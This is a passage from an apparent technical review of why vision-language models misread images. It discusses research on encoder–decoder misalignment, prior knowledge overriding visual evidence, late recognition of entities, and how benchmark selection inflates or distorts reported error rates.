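Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) propose a third explanation in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. The encoder may record a detail and the decoder may know the matching concept, but the two may organise their concepts so differently that the connection between them doesn't carry over to new cases.

Two pictures can have similar encodings even when their captions have little in common, and the reverse also happens. One pair of city photographs had an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of 0.44. A pair of photographs of small birds on branches had a caption similarity of 0.97 but an image similarity of −0.06. Gideoni and colleagues attribute such differences to the data, because pictures and sentences contain different information about a scene.

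They also ask when a linear map could turn every concept's vision vector $v_i$ into its language vector $w_i$. Such a map exists exactly when, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_iv_i=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_i a_iw_i=0$$

Every linear relation among the vision vectors must also hold among the language vectors. For example, if the analogy "king minus queen equals man minus woman" holds in the vision vectors, it must also hold in the language vectors. Gideoni and colleagues tested 15,455 analogies covering 746 concepts. Text models placed the right concept among their ten best candidates more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time.

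This result doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion. The formula rules out a map from vision to language only if a relation holds in vision and fails in language. The paper mostly found relations that hold in language and fail in vision, which are an obstacle to mapping language onto vision, but a VLM's connecting layer maps vision onto language.

Their experiment with missing concepts is more direct. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 after removing a few concepts, including pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the paired images and texts. Its language model knew the words, and its image encoder could recognise all the removed concepts because it had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They didn't use the usual CLIP encoder because it had already learned from captions. The model trained without these concepts named them in 21.5% of test pictures, compared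 with 87.3% for a model trained on the full data. The first model described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust.

So a VLM can fail on a concept that its vision encoder and language model each represent. It is less clear how much this explains ordinary failures. The paired image-text data of any large VLM includes dogs, legs and the number five, yet models still miscount the legs of a five-legged dog. That combination is rare in the data, which is a different problem from a word that never appeared with an image in training.

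Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model did better on Winoground, MMVP, Vo and colleagues' counterfactual images, and a set of simple geometry tasks. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation between alignment and performance was close to zero. Gideoni and colleagues take this to mean that the better-aligned encoders weren't just better at everything. But the correlation would also have been low if the reasoning tests were too hard for all 37 models.

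Gideoni and colleagues' boldest claim is that the mismatch will persist at any scale, because it comes from the data and not from the models. The experiments can't establish this, since they cover only existing models, and some results weakly suggest that scale helps. Larger vision models did slightly better on the analogies. In the missing-concepts experiment, systems with 210 million parameters detected 1.2% and 3.8% of the missing concepts, while the larger model detected 21.5%, although the setups differed in other ways too. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that repairing the mismatch reduces failures.

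### Teaching a decoder to visualise text

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, found a related separation inside the decoder. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time in random order. Models had to count each kind of shape from either the finished picture or the code alone. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did much better with the picture. With only the code, they did no better than the text-only language models they were built from. Probes also recovered no more information about the shapes from the vision-trained decoders than from the text-only ones.

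Learning to read pictures had therefore not taught these decoders to represent a scene visually when they read about it. Singh and colleagues tried to teach them by self-distillation, in which a model learns from another copy of itself. The "teacher" copy receives the picture and the "student" copy receives the code. At the last position, training pulls the student's vector $h_S^{(\ell)}$ in each of the $L$ layers towards the teacher's:

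$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|\frac{h_S^{(\ell)}}{\|h_S^{(\ell)}\|}-\frac{h_T^{(\ell)}}{\|h_T^{(\ell)}\|}\right\|^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The student never received the counts or even the instruction to count. It still usually beat both original models at counting shapes from code, including in scenes of up to eight shapes after training on no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt already included solved examples.

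This evidence is only indirectly relevant to wrong answers about pictures, because the student reads code. It does show that training can make a decoder handle text and images more similarly, at least in an artificial setting where the code specifies the picture exactly. Captions leave out most of a scene, so the same method may work less well with photographs.

### Replacing the picture with a correct description

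Another test, which doesn't require access to the model's internal vectors, is to replace the picture with an accurate written description and ask the same question again. If the model succeeds, it must have had the knowledge and reasoning that the question requires, and it originally failed because it didn't get the relevant facts out of the picture.

Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, did this with physics and geometry problems that come with diagrams. The table shows how many of each model's wrong answers with the diagram became correct with a description written by a person. Newer models have since replaced all five.

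| Model | Physics failures recovered | Geometry failures recovered | Geometry accuracy with diagram | Geometry accuracy with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 54% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 49% | 32.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 33% | 39.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9% | 48% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11% | 58% | 30.3% | 47.3% |

In geometry, misreading the diagram seems to have caused a third to more than half of the failures. In physics, the four open models recovered few problems, which suggests they couldn't have solved most of them however well they read the diagram. Gemini recovered 61%, probably because it was better at the physics.

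These rates probably overstate the role of perception. Gemini failed on 35% of the geometry problems when given the diagram. If it recovered 54% of those, its accuracy should have risen by about 19 points, but it rose by only 2, so Gemini must have newly failed on roughly 17% of all the problems. Either the descriptions left out things that the diagrams showed, or the model's answers vary considerably between attempts. If the answers vary, the model would have solved some of the recovered problems on a second attempt with the diagram. Asking each question twice with the diagram would show how many.

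The human descriptions were imperfect substitutes in other ways too. Gemini scored 71.4% in geometry with its own descriptions of the diagrams, higher than with the human ones. Jaiswal and colleagues also used the human descriptions as the reference when grading how the models' descriptions explained the science, so the human ones apparently contained such explanations. An explanation that states the governing principle can make a physics problem easier, even for a model that read the diagram correctly.

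Recovery also doesn't show whether the evidence was missing or unused. A written description bypasses both the encoder and the decoder's lookup of the image vectors, so recovery shows only that the failure was in one of them. The method also suits only questions that require further steps after the model has read the image. An accurate description of the dog would include its five legs, so the model could copy the answer.

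## Prior knowledge that overrides the image or fails to be recalled

When a model says a five-legged dog has four legs, prior knowledge may be overriding the image. The opposite fault is failing to recall prior knowledge, as when a model recognises the tower in a photograph but can give its opening year only if the question names the tower. The two faults need different remedies, so it's useful to tell them apart.

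### How patching and ablation work

Probes can't show what a model's answers depend on, so researchers also interfere with the model while it runs. Activation patching copies the output of one component from one run into another:

1. Run the model on an input and save the output of each component, such as each attention head.
2. Run it on another input that leads to a different answer.
3. Repeat the run on that other input, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
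4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the one from the original run.

If the answer changes, the component carries information that can decide between the two answers. Ablation disables a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to test whether the model can give the same answer without it. Disabling a single head may change nothing if other heads do the same job, so researchers also disable groups of heads.

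### What colour is a strawberry usually?

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used both techniques on five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They showed the models pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" For the same picture, the correct answer is "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second.

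The models were at least 86% accurate when asked for the colour in the picture. When asked for a strawberry's usual colour, they were more than 91% accurate if the picture showed a red one. If it showed a blue one, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models tended to report the colour shown. Here the image overrides the knowledge needed to answer the question, which is the reverse of the error about the dog.

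To study how a model chooses between the two, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures on which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures per model. They then patched every attention head at the position where the model writes its answer. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The effect of a patch is

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

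where "source" is the run that supplies the saved output and "target" is the run that receives it. In an invented example, $\Delta$ is 4 for the question about the usual colour and −6 for the question about the picture. Copying one head's output from the picture run into the other lowers $\Delta$ from 4 to 1, so $R$ is $(1-4)/(-6-4)=0.3$. That head alone produces 30% of the difference between the runs.

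Most heads had almost no effect. Between 2.5% and 4.8% stood out, including some that worked against the copied answer. The table shows the effect of disabling all the heads that supported the copied answer.

| Model | Accuracy on the usual colour with a recoloured picture | Heads disabled | Knowledge-based answers that flipped | Image-based answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
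| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 32.4% | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 44.6% | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

A "flip" is a change to the competing answer, such as from "red" to "blue" when the question asks for the usual colour. The result is good evidence that these heads help cause the knowledge-based answers, because general damage to the model would be more likely to produce errors of all kinds and spoil the image-based answers too. Disabling one head flipped 58.7% of the knowledge-based answers in the smaller PaliGemma, but no single head in the larger Qwen model flipped more than 9.4%.

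Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a few particular heads to answer from knowledge. The claim about the default is less secure, because image-based answers evidently depend on particular heads too, in at least some models. The researchers selected the heads in the table by changing the question and keeping the picture. They also selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question. Disabling this second set flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of image-based answers, and in three of the five models it flipped more image-based answers than knowledge-based ones. As the researchers point out, even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main test.

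The main result extends beyond colour. On a set of other odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, disabling the corresponding heads flipped 38.1% to 59.3% of knowledge-based answers, depending on the model, and 3.7% to 14.3% of image-based ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

It's unclear how far this explains the wrong answers about the dog. If the same heads supply the usual number of legs, disabling them should change the answer from "four" to "five". The strawberry study can't test this, because it includes only pictures whose visible colour the model already reported correctly. Colour is also easier to read from a picture than a count, so the model may rely on the image more often when asked about colour.

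Another gap is natural questions, which rarely include "here" or "usually". The heads may partly respond to those words instead of weighing the image against prior knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues suggest separating these two explanations by testing every combination of question and picture. The larger model did better in both families where they compared sizes, but they tested no model above 10 billion parameters, so leading models may handle the conflict between image and knowledge differently.

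### Examples placed in the prompt

If a model can detect the extra leg but still gives the usual number, a few solved examples might be enough to correct it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, without changing any model's parameters. Before the real question, the model received up to 32 other pictures, each with the same question and the correct answer.

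The test has 650 ordinary and 510 counterfactual images and covers leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the positions of two objects. Gemini generated or edited both kinds of image, and two people checked each one without knowing the intended answer. The examples covered the answers as evenly as possible, so a model couldn't raise its score by repeating the most frequent one.

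With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This suggests the examples taught the models more than how to format an answer, which should have raised accuracy on both kinds of image. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families also improved by 9.7 to 30.3 points on the two kinds combined. Gemma-4-31B reached the highest accuracy, 86.6%.

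In CounterCount, warnings that some counts were unrealistic added only 4.3 points, so examples may work much better than instructions, although the models and images differ. However, the study that introduced the five-legged dogs found that examples helped little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few examples and too little variety in their answers.

They take the gains as evidence that the models already had the necessary visual abilities, which seems right in that the parameters never changed. But it doesn't follow that prior knowledge had been overriding what the models saw. "How many legs does this animal have?" can be a question about the species. The examples make clear that it is about the picture, and also show that many of the pictures are odd. On counting, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 32.6 points on counterfactual images but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, which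 suggests that it had become somewhat too ready to give an unusual number.

The examples helped less when the visual task was hard. Gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. The effect was inconsistent on plain pictures of 8 to 16 shapes, where there is no usual number to recall. For pictures of 10 or 15 shapes, accuracy was lower with examples than without them.

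#### Attention and masking

To find out how the examples work, Wang and colleagues used tools that translate an image vector into the words it most resembles. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some vectors translate to "peacock", which points to the usual answer, and others to "leg", which points to the correct one. With 16 examples in the prompt, small and large versions of both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 attended less to the "peacock" vectors and more to the "leg" vectors at the answer position.

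Attention alone is weak evidence about the cause, because it shows which vectors a head draws on but not what information it takes from them or whether the answer depends on that information. The shift in attention also appeared in the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, whose accuracy on counterfactual colours rose by only 0.3 points. In the strawberry study, the important heads in PaliGemma gave about the same share of attention to the image for both questions, even though disabling them flipped most knowledge-based answers.

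Wang and colleagues therefore also blocked the vectors that point to the usual answer, this time without examples in the prompt. As a control, they blocked the same number of image vectors chosen at random from the rest of the picture. The table shows how much accuracy across ordinary and counterfactual images combined rose when they blocked the vectors that point to the usual answer.

| Model | Counting | Colour | Shape |
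|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +14.2 | +15.0 | +6.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +17.9 | +9.2 | +3.2 |

The targeted blocking did better than random blocking on all five tasks in both models. This is much stronger evidence that recognising the peacock contributes to the wrong answer than the attention shift is, because blocking changes what the model can use. The random vectors may come mostly from the background, so a stricter control would block parts of the bird that don't translate to "peacock". That would show whether the effect comes from the bird's identity or from hiding part of the bird. The test shows that this route exists, but not that examples work by the same route.

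### Recognising the subject too late

The opposite fault, failing to recall prior knowledge, can occur when a question is about an entity (a particular person, place or species). In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) first asked models to name the entity in each picture. For the entities a model named correctly, they then asked the same factual question in two ways, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"

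LLaVA-1.5-7B was 45.3% accurate when the question named the person or place and 27.6% accurate when the model had to use the picture instead. Accuracy dropped by 12.1 points for a LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters and by 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL. When asked for the spouse or parent of the person in the picture, the models often named that person instead. They had apparently recognised the person but not retrieved the fact.

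Cohen and colleagues propose an explanation based on the order of a decoder's layers. Besides attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part that processes every position separately. When a question contains a name, the feed-forward parts of the early layers retrieve facts about it, and later layers carry the relevant fact to the answer. When a photograph replaces the name, the decoder must first work out who is pictured. If it does so only in its later layers, the layers that retrieve facts have already run, and few layers remain to find the answer.

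To find where recognition happens, the researchers ran a LLaVA model on a picture of one entity and replaced its image vectors, at a chosen layer, with those from a picture of another. If the text positions haven't yet taken the identity from the image, the model should name the second entity. It did so when the vectors were replaced at layers up to the middle of the decoder, around layer 16. The answer switched back to the first entity at layer 17, 20 or 24, depending on the model. This gives an upper limit for when recognition happens, because the identity could be available in the image vectors before the text positions use it.

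*Hopping Too Late* (2024) found a similar problem in text-only language models on questions that require recalling two facts in sequence. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often corrected the answer, which suggests that the model had retrieved the first fact too late to use the layers that held the second.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 VLMs, which saw an image of an entity, with language models that received the entity's name as text. It used only questions on which the VLM had identified the entity. Eleven VLMs did worse than the language models. Accuracy fell from 41% to 23% in LLaVA-MORE-8B and from 77% to 73% in GPT-4o, while two Gemma 3 models showed no drop. Probing results suggest that the gap arises when a VLM recognizes the object late. In the LLaVA models, a probe could identify the object reliably only from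 the middle or later layers, whereas in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it could do so from early layers. Late recognition is therefore not inevitable, and more extensive training on images may prevent it.

Venhoff and colleagues then used patching to test whether late recognition causes the errors. They selected questions that the language model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model wrongly, and copied the language model's early feed-forward outputs for the entity's name into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, probably because they already contain facts about the entity and can help at any position. Only the remaining 19 points depend on where the outputs are placed, so late recognition is probably a cause of the errors but not the full explanation.

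Another remedy is to have the model write out its reasoning. Once it has written the entity's name, the early layers can process that name as text. Accuracy rose from 56% to 71% for Pixtral-Large and from 28% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while their language-only counterparts gained only 4 and 5 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't benefit.

One result suggests that late recognition causes few of the errors on hard questions. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The model could name the entity in 35% and 47% of the pictures but answered only 6% and 11% of the questions correctly. Including the entity's name in the question raised accuracy to only 8% and 14%, so the model must have lacked most of the facts or failed to recall them even when given the name.

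### Sorting errors with an attribution tree

To separate these possibilities question by question, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, built an attribution tree, a fixed series of tests that gives each question a label. (The lead author is Khang Vo, not the Vo of the five-legged dogs.) They used 4,863 questions from Cohen and colleagues' dataset, PopVQA, about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plant and animal species. They had already removed yes-or-no questions and any that one of their four models could answer with a blank white picture. The tests run as follows:

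1. **Recognition.** The model must answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the correct entity and "no" for three distractors of the same type, such as three other insects. Otherwise, the label is "unknown entity". A model that guessed at random would pass only one time in 16.
2. **Degraded image.** The researchers take pictures that the model recognises and blur, compress, shrink and add noise to them in up to four steps. The first copy in which the model no longer recognises the entity becomes an example of "visual-evidence failure".
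3. **Original question.** If the model recognises the entity in the undamaged picture and answers the factual question correctly, the label is "success".
4. **Question naming the entity.** If the original answer was wrong, the model gets the question again with the name included. A correct answer gives the label "unrecallable fact", and another wrong answer gives "unknown fact".

For example, one model was given a picture of Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, and answered that the palace was in Beijing. When asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, the model answered no and identified it as the Forbidden City. The answer "Beijing" was consistent with that misidentification. The model failed at the recognition step, so the label is "unknown entity".

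In another case, a model said that an insect was native to the east coast of North America. It correctly confirmed that the insect was a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia. If it also rejects the three distractors, it is then asked where the pale tussock moth is native. If it answers "Europe and Asia", it can retrieve the fact from the name but not from the picture, so the fact is "unrecallable". If it says "North America" again, the fact is "unknown".

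The table shows the range across the four models, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters. It omits visual-evidence failures because the researchers created those themselves.

| Label | Species questions | PopVQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

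Most errors therefore occurred after the model had passed the recognition test. The ranges above imply that naming the entity corrected only 17% to 30% of such errors on species and 28% to 36% on PopVQA.

Even those figures probably overstate late recognition. Gemma-3-12B showed no gap in Venhoff and colleagues' comparison, yet at least 13% of its answers here count as unrecallable facts. One reason may be that only wrong answers get another attempt, so some become correct by luck, as may have happened with the described diagrams. Another is that confirming a name is easier than producing it. A model may answer "yes" to "pale tussock moth" without being able to produce the name, in which case the question that names the moth supplies information the model lacked.

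Khang Vo and colleagues warn that the labels describe how a model behaves in these tests and don't establish the cause of an error. An "unknown fact", for instance, may still be stored in the model's parameters.

#### Predicting the fault before the model answers

The researchers also trained a probe for each decision in the tree, using the decoder's internal vectors from before it writes an answer. They scored each probe on how well it ranked the examples. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of examples in the probe's target category.

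| Decision | Best probe's average score | Reported random score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model recognise the entity? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Is the answer right, given recognition? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unrecallable or unknown fact? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

Vectors from the last image position worked best for the two decisions about recognition, and vectors from the end of the prompt for the two about facts. The probe scored 97.0 at detecting heavy artificial damage, which is much easier than judging whether an ordinary photograph is clear enough.

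Khang Vo and colleagues call the signal for the last decision weak because the probe scores 53.5, barely above the random score of 49.8. However, the random scores for degraded images and unrecallable facts may have been swapped. The researchers made the groups of degraded images and unknown entities equal in size, so a random ranking should score about 50 for degraded images, but the reported score is 31.4. Unrecallable facts make up roughly 17% to 36% of the cases in the last decision, which fits 31.4 much better than 49.8. If the scores were swapped, the last probe is more useful than the researchers claim, though still far from reliable.

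#### Matching the remedy to the fault

Finally, the researchers used the predicted label to choose a remedy. GPT-5 carried it out, and the original model then answered again:

- For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 produced a clearer version of the picture.
- For an unknown entity, it named and briefly described what the picture showed.
- For an unrecallable fact, it put the model's own name for the entity into the question and added no facts.
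- For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three facts relevant to the question.

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. It went from 4.8–12.1% to 39.6–46.6% on species questions and from 21.9–31.5% to 55.1–64.3% on PopVQA.

These gains are large, but the baseline received no help, so they don't show how much matching the remedy to the predicted fault contributed. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from the remedy for unknown facts, in which GPT-5, a much stronger model, supplied facts that could include the answer. Giving the same questions randomly chosen remedies, or giving GPT-5's facts to every question, would show whether predicting the fault adds anything beyond the help itself.

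## How often current models fail, and how that is measured

A search or an edited picture can show that a model fails on some kind of content, but users also want to know how often to expect a wrong answer. That depends on how often the model errs on images with that content and how common such images are.

As an invented example, suppose that animals with a missing leg appear in 1% of the images people give to a model. The model answers wrongly on 60% of those images and on 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

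$$0.01\times0.60+0.99\times0.05=0.0555$$

or 5.55%. Without the failure it would be 5%, so a severe weakness adds only about half a percentage point. A test on 1,000 random images would probably miss it, because the result would be uncertain by about 1.4 points in either direction. A test on 200 images of animals with a missing leg would measure the 60% error rate to within about 7 points.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of images with the content, $e_0$ the error rate on the others and $D$ the difference between the two error rates. Then

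$$P(\text{error})=e_0+\pi D$$

The same model would be wrong 16% of the time at a veterinary clinic where 20% of the pictures show an animal with a missing leg, and 32.5% of the time on a benchmark where half the pictures do. An error rate therefore means little without a description of the images used to measure it.

### Where the strongest models stand

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared six leading systems on 55 benchmarks covering 34 capabilities. The table shows some of the results. The human scores are those reported for the benchmarks themselves.

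| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or across views | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Telling fine details apart | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Visual logic | 81.1 | 57.6–67.5 | 87.0 |
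| Recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on all seven. It matched people at reading text and at spatial reasoning in two dimensions, but trailed them by 11.3 points in counting and 21.9 in recognition.

Astra's lead of 0.2 points over people in spatial reasoning is best read as a tie, because the paper's text and tables sometimes disagree by more than that. For example, Astra trails a specialised model at outlining objects in video by 7.9 points in the text but 6.5 in the table. Rasheed and colleagues also say that higher reasoning effort helped bring spatial reasoning up to the reference level, so lower-effort settings may give worse results.

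The 55 benchmarks include the test with the five-legged dogs, but the main results give one score per capability. They therefore don't show whether Astra now counts the fifth leg.

Astra's counting looks much weaker on another benchmark. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, report a counting score of 27.5% for Astra, and that was the best of the eight models they tested. Their benchmark, from November 2026, has 2,876 questions with short answers. To be included, each question had to pass five checks:

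- The wording is clear.
- Only one answer is right.
- The image alone is enough to justify that answer.
- Three adults who haven't seen any model's answer each get it right, with a limit of 60 seconds.
- The answer can't be worked out from the text of the question.

Su and colleagues then removed questions that models already answered well. They gave each model three tries at every remaining question and counted the question as solved if any try was right. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

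| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Reading the content of a text | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Judging orientation from a given viewpoint | 108 | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Colour | 156 | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Following a line | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 37.2% | 65.6% |

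This way of scoring is generous. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each independent try, its chance of solving it within three tries is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

If all the questions were equally hard for Astra, a score of 65.6% would require its accuracy on a single try, $p$, to be only 30%. If Astra got each question either always right or always wrong, $p$ would be 65.6%. The true figure should lie between 30% and 65.6% overall, and between 10% and 27.5% for counting.

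An overall average can also hide a weakness. Counting makes up less than 5% of the questions, so a perfect counting score would raise Astra's total by only 3.3 points.

### Movement between model generations

In October 2025, students in a graduate AI course wrote questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots answered wrongly. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned these questions into *Blind-Spots-Bench*, a benchmark of 235 questions, about 43 of which ask about an image. On the image questions, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 37.8% for GPT-5 to 50.0% for GPT-5.2, 58.1% for GPT-5.4 and 58.7% for GPT-5.5. Google's rose from 36.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

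Part of this gain may arise because the students looked for questions that the models of the time got wrong, which favours later models even if they are no better. The further rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is harder to explain this way, although each score has a standard error of about 7 points. Counting was difficult here too, and no model scored above 57.14% on the 21 counting questions. Santelmo and colleagues didn't test people, so the remaining gap between models and people is unknown.

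*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a harder test, ActiveVision. Its tasks require looking back and forth across an image, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting closed loops. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 items, Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, and three people averaged 96.1%. With so few items, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 6% to 19%, which is still far below the human average.

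When tracing a path, the models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. When counting, they missed a larger share of the items as the true number grew. More reasoning helped little, but letting Fable 5 write and run image-analysis code raised its score to 50.6%. The results predate GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Astra solved 84% of the line-following questions in HumanSightBench, but there were only 25 and they may have been easier.

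BabyVision, a January 2026 test of visual tasks that young children find easy, could also show progress between model generations. Rasheed and colleagues used it, but only as part of a pooled score.

A newer version isn't always much better. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People scored 93.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and its successor GPT-6 Sol 31.2%, whereas GPT-6 Astra reached 53.6%. The large gains in HumanSightBench may therefore be specific to Astra rather than typical of its generation.

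Some general claims that VLMs are blind are out of date. Most models once scored no better than chance on MMVP, the benchmark of look-alike images. Zhang and colleagues now consider it largely saturated, although newer models still had trouble with its questions about position. Not all models are still clearly worse than people at reading text or judging spatial relations in two dimensions, at least on the benchmarks in the September study.

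Claims that models count poorly have held up better. Astra does worse than people on ordinary counting benchmarks and gets most of the counting questions in HumanSightBench wrong. Other recent models still do badly on the altered images in CounterCount.

### Why these scores are not everyday error rates

Astra scores 82.7 on counting in one study and 27.5 in the other, even though the second study allows three tries. The main reason for the gap is probably the choice of questions.

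Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 candidate questions correctly, an error rate of 5%. A benchmark's developers then discard 9,000 of the questions it got right, because these no longer reveal any weakness. The model fails on 500 of the remaining 1,000, so its error rate on the benchmark is 50%.

Su and colleagues don't state how many questions they removed at this stage, which models they used or how well a model had to do for a question to count as too easy. Readers therefore can't calculate an error rate on the original questions from the 65.6%. If Su and colleagues screened with any of the eight models they tested, those models may score lower than the others for that reason alone.

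HumanSightBench's checks with people also exaggerate the average difference between people and models. A question stays in the benchmark only if all three people who check it answer correctly, which removes many questions that both people and models find hard. This is sensible for finding failures that people wouldn't make. Su and colleagues warn that their scores don't estimate how common errors are in everyday use.

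Selection affects the other benchmarks too. Rasheed and colleagues favoured difficult benchmarks that left room for improvement, and Blind-Spots-Bench includes questions because chatbots failed on them. ActiveVision uses artificial scenes that make shortcuts hard.

To estimate an everyday error rate, researchers would need a random sample of the images and questions that people give to a model, with the answers checked by people, because a model grading them would add its own mistakes. None of these benchmarks uses such a sample. Even a good sample would give the error rate only for the users it came from, as the veterinary clinic example shows.

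### Removing or changing the image

A high score can also mislead if a model can answer without looking closely at the image. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models on several benchmarks, including POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. The last four rows of the table cover only questions about objects in the original photograph.

| Change to the image | Measure | Range across models |
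|---|---|---|
| None | Correct answers | 94–98% |
| Three quarters blacked out | Correct answers | 76–81% |
| Image removed | Correct answers | 50–57% |
| None | "Yes" answers | 93–99% |
| Object's own pixels blacked out | "Yes" answers | 67–94% |
| Box around the object blacked out | "Yes" answers | 44–84% |
| Object replaced with an unrelated one (six models) | "Yes" answers | 27–63% |

Accuracy on POPE falls to about chance without the image, but models still do fairly well when most of the photograph is missing. Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such benchmarks overstates how much models rely on fine visual detail.

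The result with three quarters blacked out is less surprising than it looks, because about half of POPE's questions concern absent objects. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't find the object would get all of those right. It could then reach 80% by detecting only 60% of the objects present, many of which may still be partly visible.

Blacking out only an object's own pixels leaves its outline visible. A black bicycle-shaped patch against a wall is good evidence of a bicycle, so people might also answer "yes" when asked if the image contains one. Covering the object's whole bounding box removes the outline but also hides some of the surroundings.

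Replacing the object is the best test of the three because the correct answer normally changes to "no". LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" to 63% of these questions, and the best model to 27%. Some of these answers could be right, because the photograph may contain a second object of the same kind or the edit may have failed. Having people check the edited images would make the result more reliable.

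A model's answer can also stay the same while its confidence falls. Lan and colleagues measured the margin

$$\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

which is positive when the model favours "yes". Removing or replacing the object lowered it, which shows that the models had registered the change to some extent. The margin usually remained higher than with no image at all, probably because the rest of the scene still suggested the object.

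When Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as a possible answer, six of the seven models almost never chose it, even though they couldn't determine the answer without the image.

Another of the benchmarks, A-OKVQA, asks questions that draw on general knowledge. Without the image, the models still got 38% to 51% right. Guessing would give 25% with the usual four options, so the models could probably answer some questions from knowledge or wording alone.

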